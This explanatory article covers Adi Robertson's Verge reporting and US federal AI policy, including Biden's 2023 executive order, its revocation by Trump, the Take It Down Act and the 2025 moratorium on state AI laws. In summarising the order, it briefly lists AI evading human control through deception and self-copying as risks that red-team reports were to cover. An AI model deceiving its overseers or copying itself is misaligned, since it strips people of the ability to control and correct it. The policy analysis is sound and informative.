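# Adi Robertson's reporting on US federal AI policy from Biden to Trump

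## Adi Robertson, The Verge's policy desk and the Biden order

Adi Robertson is a journalist who covers technology and public policy for The Verge, an American technology news site. She has worked there since it was founded in 2011 and is now its senior editor for tech and policy. US government policy on artificial intelligence has changed sharply during her time on that beat. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed a long executive order on AI safety. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and over the following year his administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

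Robertson covered older debates about the internet before she turned to AI policy. The Verge's staff profile lists copyright law, online free expression, virtual reality, DIY biohacking and the history of computing among her subjects. A speaker biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology-law centre in Colorado, also lists content moderation and three web games she designed, including *You Have To Ban The President*. She was policy editor by February 2024, when Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, interviewed her about deepfakes on his podcast *Decoder*.

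Robertson writes in several forms, some much more opinionated than others. Her Verge feed includes reported analysis, such as a March 2026 piece on two jury verdicts against Meta that presents opposing views from legal scholars and leaves the outcome open. She also writes columns for The Stepback, a weekly newsletter that covers how one story started, how it's going and what happens next. In those columns she argues outright, under headlines like "America desperately needs new privacy laws". Her short posts run to a paragraph or two and often come from a courtroom; she filed a string of them from the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Some pieces have two bylines, so a reader can't safely attribute a sentence in them to Robertson alone.

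Adi Robertson's colleagues wrote much of The Verge's best-known reporting on federal AI policy. Hayden Field's *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (June 2025) covered a proposal to bar states from enforcing AI laws. Lauren Feiner, a senior policy reporter, covered the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 policy document. Tina Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* described how Steve Bannon and other pro-Trump populists helped defeat the congressional proposal. Nguyen also covered Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, and she discusses that reporting in *How Silicon Valley turned Trump into a fellow broligarch* (2025), an issue of her Verge newsletter, Regulator.

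A byline names the reporter, but an editor may commission a story, cut it, question its sourcing and rewrite its headline without being named on the page. Robertson's job title is therefore no evidence that she edited any particular article, let alone that she agrees with it.

### Executive orders and preemption

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, issued without a vote in Congress. It relies on powers the president already has under the Constitution or existing statutes, and a successor can cancel it by signing another order. Press coverage from 2023, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, warned of this weakness in Biden's order. It quoted Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, who thought Congress was too polarised to pass meaningful AI legislation in the near future. On that view, Biden used an order because Congress was unlikely to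 pass a law.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, as when a valid federal law conflicts with a state's. It normally requires an act of Congress, or a rule that Congress has authorised an agency to make, so a president cannot strike down a California statute by instructing the Secretary of Commerce. This limit explains why Trump could end Biden's AI policy quickly but has found the states much harder to deal with.

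### What the Biden order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is 36 pages long. It opens with eight principles, including safety, competition, support for workers, civil rights and privacy, then gives agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines.

Section 4.2 of the order reached furthest into private companies. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's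 examples are making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the company added safeguards to the version it sold.

That describes what a model can do, which is hard to know before the model exists, so the order also supplied a measure that a company could calculate in advance. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual arithmetic steps. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Anyone who acquired or built a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre also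 had to report its location and total computing power. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Companies above the line had to give the government three kinds of information:

- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it from physical and cyber intrusion;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are in effect the model itself), and how they guarded them;
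- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The red-team results were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Until NIST produced it, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 required disclosure but did not set a score that a model had to reach or let Commerce hold up a release.

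Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct parts of private industry for national defence. Under a separate law on international economic emergencies, he told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, and requiring foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities. Cloud companies would have no new obligations until the rules took effect.

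Almost all the other requirements in the order's safety chapter applied to the government. NIST had 270 days to write a generative-AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a second companion on secure software development, and guidelines for red-teaming. The Department of Energy had the same period to plan tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Agencies overseeing critical infrastructure had to assess that infrastructure's exposure to AI every year, and the Treasury had to publish a report on how banks should manage AI-related cyber risks. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security each had to try using AI to find vulnerabilities in government software.

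Biden declared that his administration would not tolerate AI that disadvantages people "already too often denied equal opportunity", and he named hiring, housing and healthcare. Lauren Feiner (2024), in *What a second Trump presidency means for tech*, wrote that in practice agencies were to write testing standards and guardrails against discriminatory uses of AI, such as in allocating housing or deciding criminal cases. Under the privacy principle, agencies also had to use privacy-protecting techniques where appropriate when they handled personal data. Biden also called on Congress to pass a bipartisan data privacy law, as the law firm Baker Botts noted, but the call was not binding.

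The order's definition of "agency" also excludes independent regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission, so Biden could only encourage them to act. The order therefore had less control over ordinary commercial uses of AI than its language about consumers suggests.

*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying mainly to government. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the whole text on Halloween 2023 and wrote in *On the Executive Order* that it mostly demanded a lot of reports, nearly all from within the government.

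### The argument over the order

Before the 2024 election, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they called "dangerous", according to Tech.co's *Trump Reverses Biden's AI Safety Law* (2025). Feiner reported that conservatives saw using the Defense Production Act to force transparency on AI companies as government overreach. When the order was repealed, The Washington Times (2025) quoted Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who credited it to "AI doomers & decels" (people who fear AI or want to slow it down) and argued that most of AI's problems call for faster innovation. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, reported that Trump demanded AI "free from ideological bias", which set him against Biden's provisions on equity.

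The order's defenders emphasized the risk to the public. At the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of a "moral, ethical, and societal duty" to protect people from AI's harms while spreading its benefits (Biden, 2023, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*). *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order* (Jones, 2023) reported that experts were impressed that the government had for once got "ahead of things". Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* reported that experts thought the order insufficient, and *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) gathered doubts about how it would work in practice.

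The order's text supports some of the critics' objections but not others. The Washington Times's phrase "government-imposed constraints" overstates the burden, since the main binding requirement was a duty to report, and it fell on the few companies able to afford 10²⁶ operations. Biden also promised in the order to attract the world's AI talent "not just to study, but to stay", which suggests he wasn't trying to slow the industry down. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Biden used a statute about defence production to demand continuing reports on commercial products, including some that companies had only begun to plan. The order also anticipated heavier regulation in one area, critical infrastructure. Once Homeland Security had built NIST's framework into its safety guidelines for that infrastructure, officials were to take steps towards making all or part of those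 guidelines mandatory.

### The revocation and what outlasted it

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in a longer document titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The law firm Wiley's alert, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), noted that he had signalled the move for months. Axios (2025) reported that Trump revoked nearly 80 Biden orders that day and had offered no replacement for the AI order.

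Trump issued the replacement order on 23 January, making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Arnold & Porter, *The Trump AI Executive Order*, 2025). His science, AI and national security advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that agencies could suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Trump also called for an AI action plan and revised White House guidance on how agencies use and buy AI.

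The repeal ended the reporting duty at once. In *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, Kevin Frazier (2025) emphasised the loss of the government's new system for testing the most advanced ("frontier") models. He also noted that the repeal cancelled Biden's instructions for federal agencies to adopt AI, an aim Trump shared.

Much of the work under Biden's order survived its revocation, largely because agencies had already finished it. The order's 90-day and 270-day deadlines had all passed by the summer of 2024, and revoking it did not withdraw guidelines that had already been published. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that completed items would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced them. Unfinished work was more vulnerable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, explained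 that career officials usually respond to a repeal by halting new projects, winding down those rejected on review, and resuming the rest only when the new administration approves.

Federal testing of AI models continued under Trump in a different form. Biden's order led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The department kept an AI standards centre under Trump. The Machine Herald's *Policy & Regulation* page reports that in 2026 the department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, extending a programme that began with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

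On 2 June 2026 Trump signed his own order on frontier models. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it a notable departure for a deregulatory administration. The National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, and their developers may give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order may not be read as creating a mandatory licence. Biden had required companies to send the government information about their models, whereas Trump's order lets them choose whether to give access to the models themselves.

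### Robertson on the order

No signed piece by Robertson on the order's signing in autumn 2023 or its revocation has been found. The closest is a *Decoder* conversation from February 2024, in which Patel asked a question that mentioned the order, joking that Biden had told companies not to "do bad stuff" and that they had all agreed. The joke conflates the order with the voluntary promises that preceded it. Robertson's reply was about self-regulation and did not address the order. She said AI companies seemed open to regulating themselves, partly because they wanted to avoid the trouble that unflattering fakes of real people could cause, but that nobody yet knew how well they would enforce their own rules.

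Robertson doubted one remedy that the order favoured, which was labelling AI-generated content. Biden had promised "effective labeling and content provenance mechanisms", but she pointed out that anyone can alter an open-source image generator to omit the watermark, and that most people won't bother to check a label they have to look up. The best case she had heard for watermarks was Adobe's, that people might in time learn to distrust images without one. On legislation, she preferred narrow bills. She thought a proposal aimed at sexually explicit fakes of real people was much safer than a general federal right to one's likeness, which could restrict parody, documentaries and news reporting. Her argument concerned free speech and deepfakes, so her views on reporting thresholds or the Defense Production Act can't be inferred from it.

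In her February 2026 Stepback column, Robertson took up privacy, an issue Biden had left unresolved. She observed that Congress still had not passed a law governing how private companies collect personal data, despite repeated attempts by both parties. She added that rules are of little use if the government will not enforce them fairly, linking to a Verge essay on "gangster tech regulation" published the day Trump revoked the Biden order.

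## Robertson's argument about unfair enforcement

Robertson gave fair enforcement only one line near the end of her February 2026 privacy column, but she had discussed it at length in an early 2025 essay about a bill on sexual deepfakes. She argued that a rule protects people only if the government applies it evenly. If officials excuse companies that please the president and pursue those that don't, the public bears the rule's burdens and gets little of its protection.

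The Verge calls this way of governing "gangster tech regulation", after the essay *Welcome to the era of gangster tech regulation*, which Robertson's column links to. In *How Meta's MAGA heel turn is a play for global power*, Patel presented the phrase as the publication's shared term, so Robertson's use of it doesn't show that she wrote the essay.

Patel illustrated the idea with Meta and TikTok soon after Trump's inauguration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had just ended fact-checking on the company's platforms and loosened its rules on hate speech. Patel saw this partly as a bid for Trump's help against the European Union, whose Digital Services Act could subject social media companies to heavy and expensive regulation. Congress had banned TikTok unless the app came out of Chinese control. Trump declined to enforce that law, then proposed that the US government own half of TikTok.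 Patel saw in both cases a theory of power "entirely focused on outcomes", in which it doesn't matter whether the process was fair.

Favours of this kind are hard to prove, and companies that seek them don't always succeed. In *How the MAGA goon squad became tech lobbyists*, Nguyen (2025) reported an allegation by Roger Alford, whom the Justice Department had fired from its antitrust division. Alford said that when Hewlett Packard Enterprise wanted approval to buy a rival, Juniper Networks, two lobbyists with ties to Trump secretly made a deal with an aide to the attorney general. The department replied that it had decided the merger on its merits. Meta had also hired Trump allies, but the government's antitrust case against it was still under way.

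### The Take It Down Act

Robertson developed the argument in writing about the Take It Down Act, a federal law against nonconsensual intimate imagery, which includes both real sexual pictures shared without the subject's consent and AI-generated fakes. Miers's *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* traces the law to October 2023, when classmates of two high school students used "nudify" tools to turn photos from the students' social media into explicit images. The two students' families asked for federal action. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored the bill. It passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

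The act makes it a federal crime to publish such images of an identifiable person. Platforms that host users' posts must also delete an image within 48 hours of a valid request. *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that they must make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies too. Reddick, Rohol and Currier Stoffel (2025), in *Congress Passes Take It Down Act*, note that platforms had one year to develop a removal process, so enforcement was due to start on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive business practice.

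Supporters could point to a real gap in the law. *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (DiResta, Franks and colleagues, 2025) describes the act as the first major federal law to target these images directly and require tech companies to do something about them. Victims had relied on a patchwork of state laws, which Robertson herself notes don't typically deal with large platforms. Ms. Magazine's *How the Take It Down Act Tackles Nonconsensual Deepfake Porn* (2025) calls the act a lifeline because victims can use it to force a removal, but also criticises the act's burdensome procedures.

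Free-speech groups objected mainly to the removal clause. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, pointed out that the clause could cover almost any image with intimate or sexual content, which is broader than the act's definition of nonconsensual imagery. The clause also lacks safeguards against bad-faith requests. EFF expected platforms to rely on automated filters, which frequently flag lawful posts. Brown, in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, quoted Representative Thomas Massie, who called the measure "ripe for abuse, with unintended consequences".

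Trump gave these critics an example when he praised the bill before Congress on 4 March 2025. He said, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too if you don't mind", and complained that nobody gets treated worse online than he does. EFF took this as a plan to remove content about him. The act covers intimate images and gives nobody a right to have insults deleted, but a platform afraid of the FTC might delete them anyway.

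### Robertson's case against the act

In *The Take It Down Act isn't a law, it's a weapon*, written while the bill was still in Congress, Robertson focused on enforcement rather than drafting. She accepted that the bill could be a positive step "in a normal world". She said people usually argue about how much lawful speech or private messaging the public should put at risk to help victims. That argument assumes the victims will get the help, and Robertson thought they probably wouldn't, because in her view the administration treats laws "as bargaining chips or ammunition".

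Robertson's main example was X, where people had spread explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift in 2024. Its owner, Elon Musk, had cut much of the moderation team that would have to handle removals. When Robertson wrote, Musk also headed the Department of Government Efficiency, which was cutting other agencies' funding and might already have begun dismissing FTC staff. She questioned whether the FTC would step in if X ignored the act. She had the same doubt about Meta, because Zuckerberg had won Trump's approval, and about TikTok, because Trump planned for the government to own half of it.

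Platforms out of favour, by contrast, could face punitive enforcement. Musk frequently attacks Wikipedia, and Robertson could imagine the FTC opening a punitive investigation after trolls had spammed the site with deepfakes. Wikipedia's nonprofit status might not protect it, since *Why a new anti-revenge porn law has free speech experts alarmed* reports that the FTC can act under the law even against a host that isn't a commercial entity. It is less clear whether an encyclopedia counts as a site that "primarily" provides a forum for users' content. Critics also think the act could create liability for end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Robertson suggested that Trump could threaten Apple with that liability until it invested enough in American factories.

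Robertson argued that a new law would make it easier for a president to punish his enemies, even one with little regard for the law. She said that courts were still restraining the administration to some extent, and that a judge can more easily throw out a claim with no legal basis. If the administration can use a new statute as a pretext, the target has to pay for a long legal fight while courts work out what the law means. She made the case again on *Decoder*, in The Verge's *Why Trump can't be trusted with Congress' new anti-deepfake bill*.

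Some of the act's natural supporters shared Robertson's worry about the FTC. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit dedicated to ending revenge porn and led by the law professor Mary Anne Franks, objected that the agency's chair had promised to punish platforms "on an ideological, as opposed to principled, basis". This strongly supports Robertson's argument, because the group has good reason to want a law against these images to work.

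She overstated the point, though, when she wrote that Congress had accepted it was "passing suggestions, not laws", because she acknowledged in the same essay that prosecutors could use the act against some of the people who make and spread the images. Her example of X is also dated, since Musk left the government less than two weeks after Trump signed the act and no longer had a role in the FTC's budget when the removal duty began. Her argument holds up better as the narrower claim that the platform half of the act depends on one agency's willingness to confront some of the most powerful companies in the country.

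That willingness became testable on 19 May 2026. A fair test would compare how the FTC treats similar failures at a platform the administration favours and at one it dislikes. Counting cases wouldn't be enough, since an agency can bring many cases and still pick its targets for political reasons. The LPE Project's *Market Governance in Trumpworld* describes an FTC that has kept limited room for enforcement under Trump while its rhetoric has become openly conservative and hostile to the Biden administration.

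Robertson's argument could also mean a long wait for victims. She suggested that the debate over federal platform rules could restart once Congress wants to be "a real branch of government again", and that people should meanwhile turn to the states, protests, boycotts and exposés. Tech Policy Press' *The Dance With Big Tech Is Different Under Trump 2.0* predicts that the present moment won't be brief, because legitimate institutions are not "easily repaired". Branum (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, points out that people from schoolchildren to members of Congress are already suffering the harm.

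### What the TikTok ban shows about penalties

A company might obey a law that the current president won't enforce, because the next president might enforce it. If so, Robertson was too quick to assume that favoured companies would ignore the Take It Down Act. The TikTok ban is the best available evidence, and it partly supports both views.

According to Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't*, Congress wrote the ban to depend as little as possible on the executive. App stores and cloud providers that kept carrying the app faced penalties of $5,000 for each American user. TikTok had 170 million, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. The threat of penalties initially deterred Apple and Google, which pulled the app on 19 January 2025. Patel observed later that month that they still weren't taking the risk of restoring it, even though Trump had said he would ignore the law.

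Brookings describes an executive branch openly nullifying federal law while America's most sophisticated corporations "choose to play along". Even a ruinous fine stops deterring companies when the only official who can collect it has promised not to. Changing who can enforce a rule would therefore do more to help it survive an unfair administration than raising the penalty.

### Independent agencies and private lawsuits

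Robertson's privacy column describes two ways of doing that, both from a long-standing wish list by a coalition that includes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the consumer group PIRG. One is a new, independent federal Data Protection Agency. The other is a private right of action, which would let individuals sue when a company breaks a privacy law. Robertson described these as obvious places to start but added that not all privacy problems have easy regulatory solutions.

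Formal independence may not be enough to keep a regulator fair. The FTC is already an independent regulator, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's complaint was about how its chair was using it. A data agency would also have to police the government. Robertson's column describes immigration agents harassing citizens they had identified with facial recognition and data analytics, and a regulator loyal to the same president would be badly placed to object. She mentions a different approach, the Data Justice Act, a model law by scholars at New York University that would limit what data the state may collect and use, leaving officials with less data to abuse selectively.

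Private lawsuits don't need the president's approval. Robertson notes in her column that Illinois's biometric privacy law has led to suits against Meta and others. But her reporting on app stores shows how slow and imperfect such suits can be. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 and won an order letting developers link to outside payment systems. Courts later found that Apple had deliberately failed to comply, and Amazon's Kindle app didn't get a link for buying books until mid-2025.

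A private plaintiff can also settle on terms that suit itself. In January 2026, Robertson and her colleague Sean Hollister reported for The Verge on a hearing in Epic's separate case against Google. Judge James Donato asked whether a new partnership, under which Epic would spend $800 million on Google's services, had reduced Epic's incentive to seek terms that would help other developers. Epic's chief executive denied it, saying his company was the one paying.

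### The Meta verdicts

Lawsuits can also harm speech, and Robertson took that risk seriously in her March 2026 article on two jury verdicts against Meta. A New Mexico jury agreed with the state that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms. A Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Instagram and YouTube had contributed to a teenager's addiction to social media. Meta's total liability came to hundreds of millions of dollars, and Meta and YouTube are both appealing. The plaintiffs got around Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, by targeting the companies' own statements and designs.

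Robertson reported that the journalist Julia Angwin hoped companies would respond by dropping "toxic" features such as infinite scrolling and beauty filters that encourage body dysmorphia, while Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt feared that a vague standard of harm would expose smaller networks to lawsuits over lawful speech. Masnick noted that New Mexico had partly blamed Meta's encrypted messaging for harm to children, which gives companies a reason to remove a feature that protects privacy. Meta had discontinued encrypted messaging on Instagram that same month.

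The law professor Blake Reid was less sure that small platforms would suffer much more than they already do in a market dominated by a few giants. But he, Masnick and the Section 230 expert Eric Goldman all warned that the fallout could hurt marginalised people who use social media to connect. Goldman said a ban could, for example, cut LGBTQ teenagers off from supportive communities. Robertson added that research had linked moderate social media use to better well-being among adolescents, and that harassment and eating-disorder communities flourished online before recommendation algorithms became dominant. She saw the appeal of punishing Meta but thought the consequences for everyone else were "much less clear".

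The same difficulty would arise if Congress let victims sue platforms that miss the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline. Enforcement would no longer depend on the FTC's politics, but every platform would have a stronger reason to delete content before checking whether the request is valid, and small sites would be least able to afford a court case over a doubtful request.

Selective enforcement is therefore a better argument against some kinds of rules than against regulation in general. The argument is strongest against broad duties that a single political appointee can enforce or ignore, and weaker when outsiders can see whether a company has complied, as when a law requires it to publish something. The Biden order's reporting duty would have been vulnerable to selective enforcement because companies reported to the Commerce Department, and the public couldn't easily tell whether officials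 were pressing one laboratory harder than another.

In her essay on the Take It Down Act, Robertson recommended state enforcement as another way around a partisan federal agency. She wrote that many state lawmakers "still seem seriously invested in the process of governance". New Mexico's case against Meta went ahead without any federal regulator. But states don't reliably write strong rules. When EPIC and PIRG graded state consumer privacy laws in 2025, only California and Maryland earned better than a C.

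## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and the AI Action Plan

Within months of Robertson's essay recommending state enforcement as a way to bypass the federal government, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. The proposed moratorium would have lasted ten years without replacing the state laws with federal rules. The R Street Institute's *In dramatic reversal, Senate kills AI-law moratorium* notes that it resembled a "learning period" that the institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, discussed the idea at a hearing in May 2025, and House Republicans put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax breaks and spending cuts.

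Robertson isn't known to have written about the moratorium. Besides Hayden Field's June feature, The Verge ran a news story on the Senate vote, *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws*. A reposted copy of that story carries only Tina Nguyen's biography. Robertson's one known article from that summer is about a later order on "woke AI".

### The House text

Under the House version, no state or local government could enforce a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" in interstate commerce. The last term was the broadest. According to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025), it covered any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and materially influences or replaces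 a human decision. A program could meet that definition without containing any AI. For example, a landlord's tenant-screening score would probably qualify even if ordinary statistics produced it.

Kyle Morse of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told Field in The Verge that the ban would therefore cover consumer protection and civil rights laws. He also thought healthcare or housing companies might call themselves AI companies to escape regulation. DLA Piper's lawyers were less certain that the ban would cover laws that apply to everyone and only incidentally affect AI. They also couldn't tell whether a state could punish breaches committed during the ten years once the ban ended. House Republicans narrowed the text before the final vote by exempting state laws that impose criminal penalties, IAPP reported.

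Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called the moratorium a "giveaway to big tech" and tried to remove it on 14 May. He failed, and the House passed the whole package by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it and then admitted on 3 June that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the 940-page bill. She threatened to vote against the package if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it.

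### Why the Senate used broadband money

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes needed to stop opponents from blocking most bills. Budget reconciliation lets budget measures pass with a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule excludes provisions that aren't really about spending, revenue or debt. A ban on enforcing state laws looks like such a provision. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had argued that the moratorium was a "necessary term and condition" of $500 million that the same part of the bill gave the Commerce Department to modernise federal computer systems, though it's hard to see why that work would require Colorado to stop enforcing its AI law.

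In early June, Cruz's committee replaced the outright ban with a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund for extending internet access. A state could keep enforcing its AI laws but would risk losing federal money. This gave the provision a direct effect on federal spending. On 21 June the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled that it satisfied the Byrd Rule, a decision Inside Global Tech called a surprise. Axios (2025) reported that the approved text called the measure a "temporary pause" instead of a "moratorium".

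Senators still disagreed about how much money was at stake. The bill added $500 million to a BEAD fund of about $42 billion, and IAPP described confusion over whether a state that kept its AI laws would lose access to only the new money or to the whole fund. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* warned that a state accepting any of the new money could forfeit its entire BEAD share. The difference mattered most to senators from rural states, where losing the whole share could leave towns without broadband.

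### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium partly because of her state's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from AI imitation. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses.

The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI (EPIC, 2025). Laws that protect people from AI usually do so by imposing requirements that AI companies don't want. EPIC concluded that states arguably still couldn't enforce the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same objection and named the ELVIS Act, in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium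 Amendment*. A court might have read the phrase more generously, but each state would have had to go to court to find out whether its law survived.

The deal lasted about a day. On Monday 30 June Steve Bannon gave the first hour of his show, *War Room*, to Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who wanted to stop the compromise. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. At about 8pm Blackburn announced that the deal was "not acceptable", and an hour later she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as cosponsor. Bannon says he had told Blackburn she didn't have to compromise; her office disputes that he persuaded her to back out. He and Davis had reason to exaggerate their influence, but a lobbyist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Nguyen that their account was basically right. The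 deal was also already weak, since 37 state attorneys general and 17 governors had written to Senate Republican leaders against the moratorium.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 early on 1 July to remove the provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote to keep it.

The margin greatly overstates opposition to preemption. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul joined the 47 Democrats to give the amendment 50 votes, and Susan Collins of Maine added the 51st. After that, other Republicans could no longer save the moratorium, and voting for it would only have put them on record as supporting an unpopular measure. Supporters had hoped Trump would endorse it overnight and give them political cover, but he stayed silent. Cruz himself urged the chamber to strike the provision and, as *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* (Brodkin,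 2025) reported, voted against his own plan.

Republicans who favoured preemption also had a practical reason to remove it from this bill. The White House wanted the package by 4 July, and Greene had threatened to oppose it in the House, which had first passed it by one vote. According to Inside Privacy, the Senate later passed the package only because Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie.

Blackburn's objection was conditional. In a statement quoted by Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she said Congress couldn't block state laws "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework. In 2026 she introduced her own AI bill, whose title describes eliminating regulatory obstacles between states as a way to advance machine intelligence. The vote therefore shows that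 the Senate wouldn't pass this moratorium in this bill, but it gives little indication of how many senators would accept a national standard that replaced state laws.

### How large was the patchwork?

Supporters of the moratorium warned of a "patchwork" of state laws that companies would struggle to follow, and often cited a figure of about 1,000. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* referred to about 1,000 AI bills "enacted or pending", a phrase that combines laws with proposals that may never pass. According to separate numbers Field got from the National Conference of State Legislatures, state lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 pieces of AI legislation in 2025 and had adopted or enacted just over 75 by June. In 2024 they had enacted 84 out of roughly 500.

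So the popular figure exaggerated the number of new laws that year about thirteenfold. But 160 measures in eighteen months is still a lot, and some legislatures had not finished for the year. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group, had counted at least 200 existing laws that the moratorium would have blocked.

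Neither total measures the problem companies were complaining about. Public Citizen's list ranges from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, and few companies have to worry about both. A better measure would count a single company's duties that conflict with each other, or that cost much more to meet in several versions than in one. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told Field that the existing laws were "very far from a patchwork" and mostly targeted the worst actors. Jutta Williams, who has worked on compliance at Google and Meta, said fragmented rules bring "a lot of cost, a lot of internal friction". Both could be right, because narrow laws can still be tedious to follow in dozens of versions.

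### The case for one national rule

Cruz presented the moratorium as necessary to American leadership in AI, and other supporters stressed competition with China. Gundani (2025) summarises the official rationale as keeping standards consistent and giving Congress time to write a national framework. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, argued that big companies could afford to comply with fifty sets of rules but small ones couldn't. Committee chair Brett Guthrie pointed out that AI also crosses state borders physically, since a data centre in one state may draw its power from another. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the same general case in July by co-signing the AI Action Plan, which called for dismantling "unnecessary regulatory barriers".

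These are good arguments for a national rule, but the moratorium didn't contain one. It would have suspended state laws and relied on Congress to act later. Obernolte hoped that Congress wouldn't need the full ten years. Kak saw little in the previous ten years to justify that hope, and thought the proposal was worse than doing nothing because it would remove protections people already had. Companies that benefited from the lack of regulation would also have had less reason to help Congress pass a national rule.

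Opponents of the moratorium included many Republicans who usually dislike regulation. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, wrote an op-ed defending states' ability to protect their citizens. A letter against the moratorium was signed by 260 state lawmakers from all fifty states. Some critics argued that the moratorium violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government. Obernolte answered that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce.

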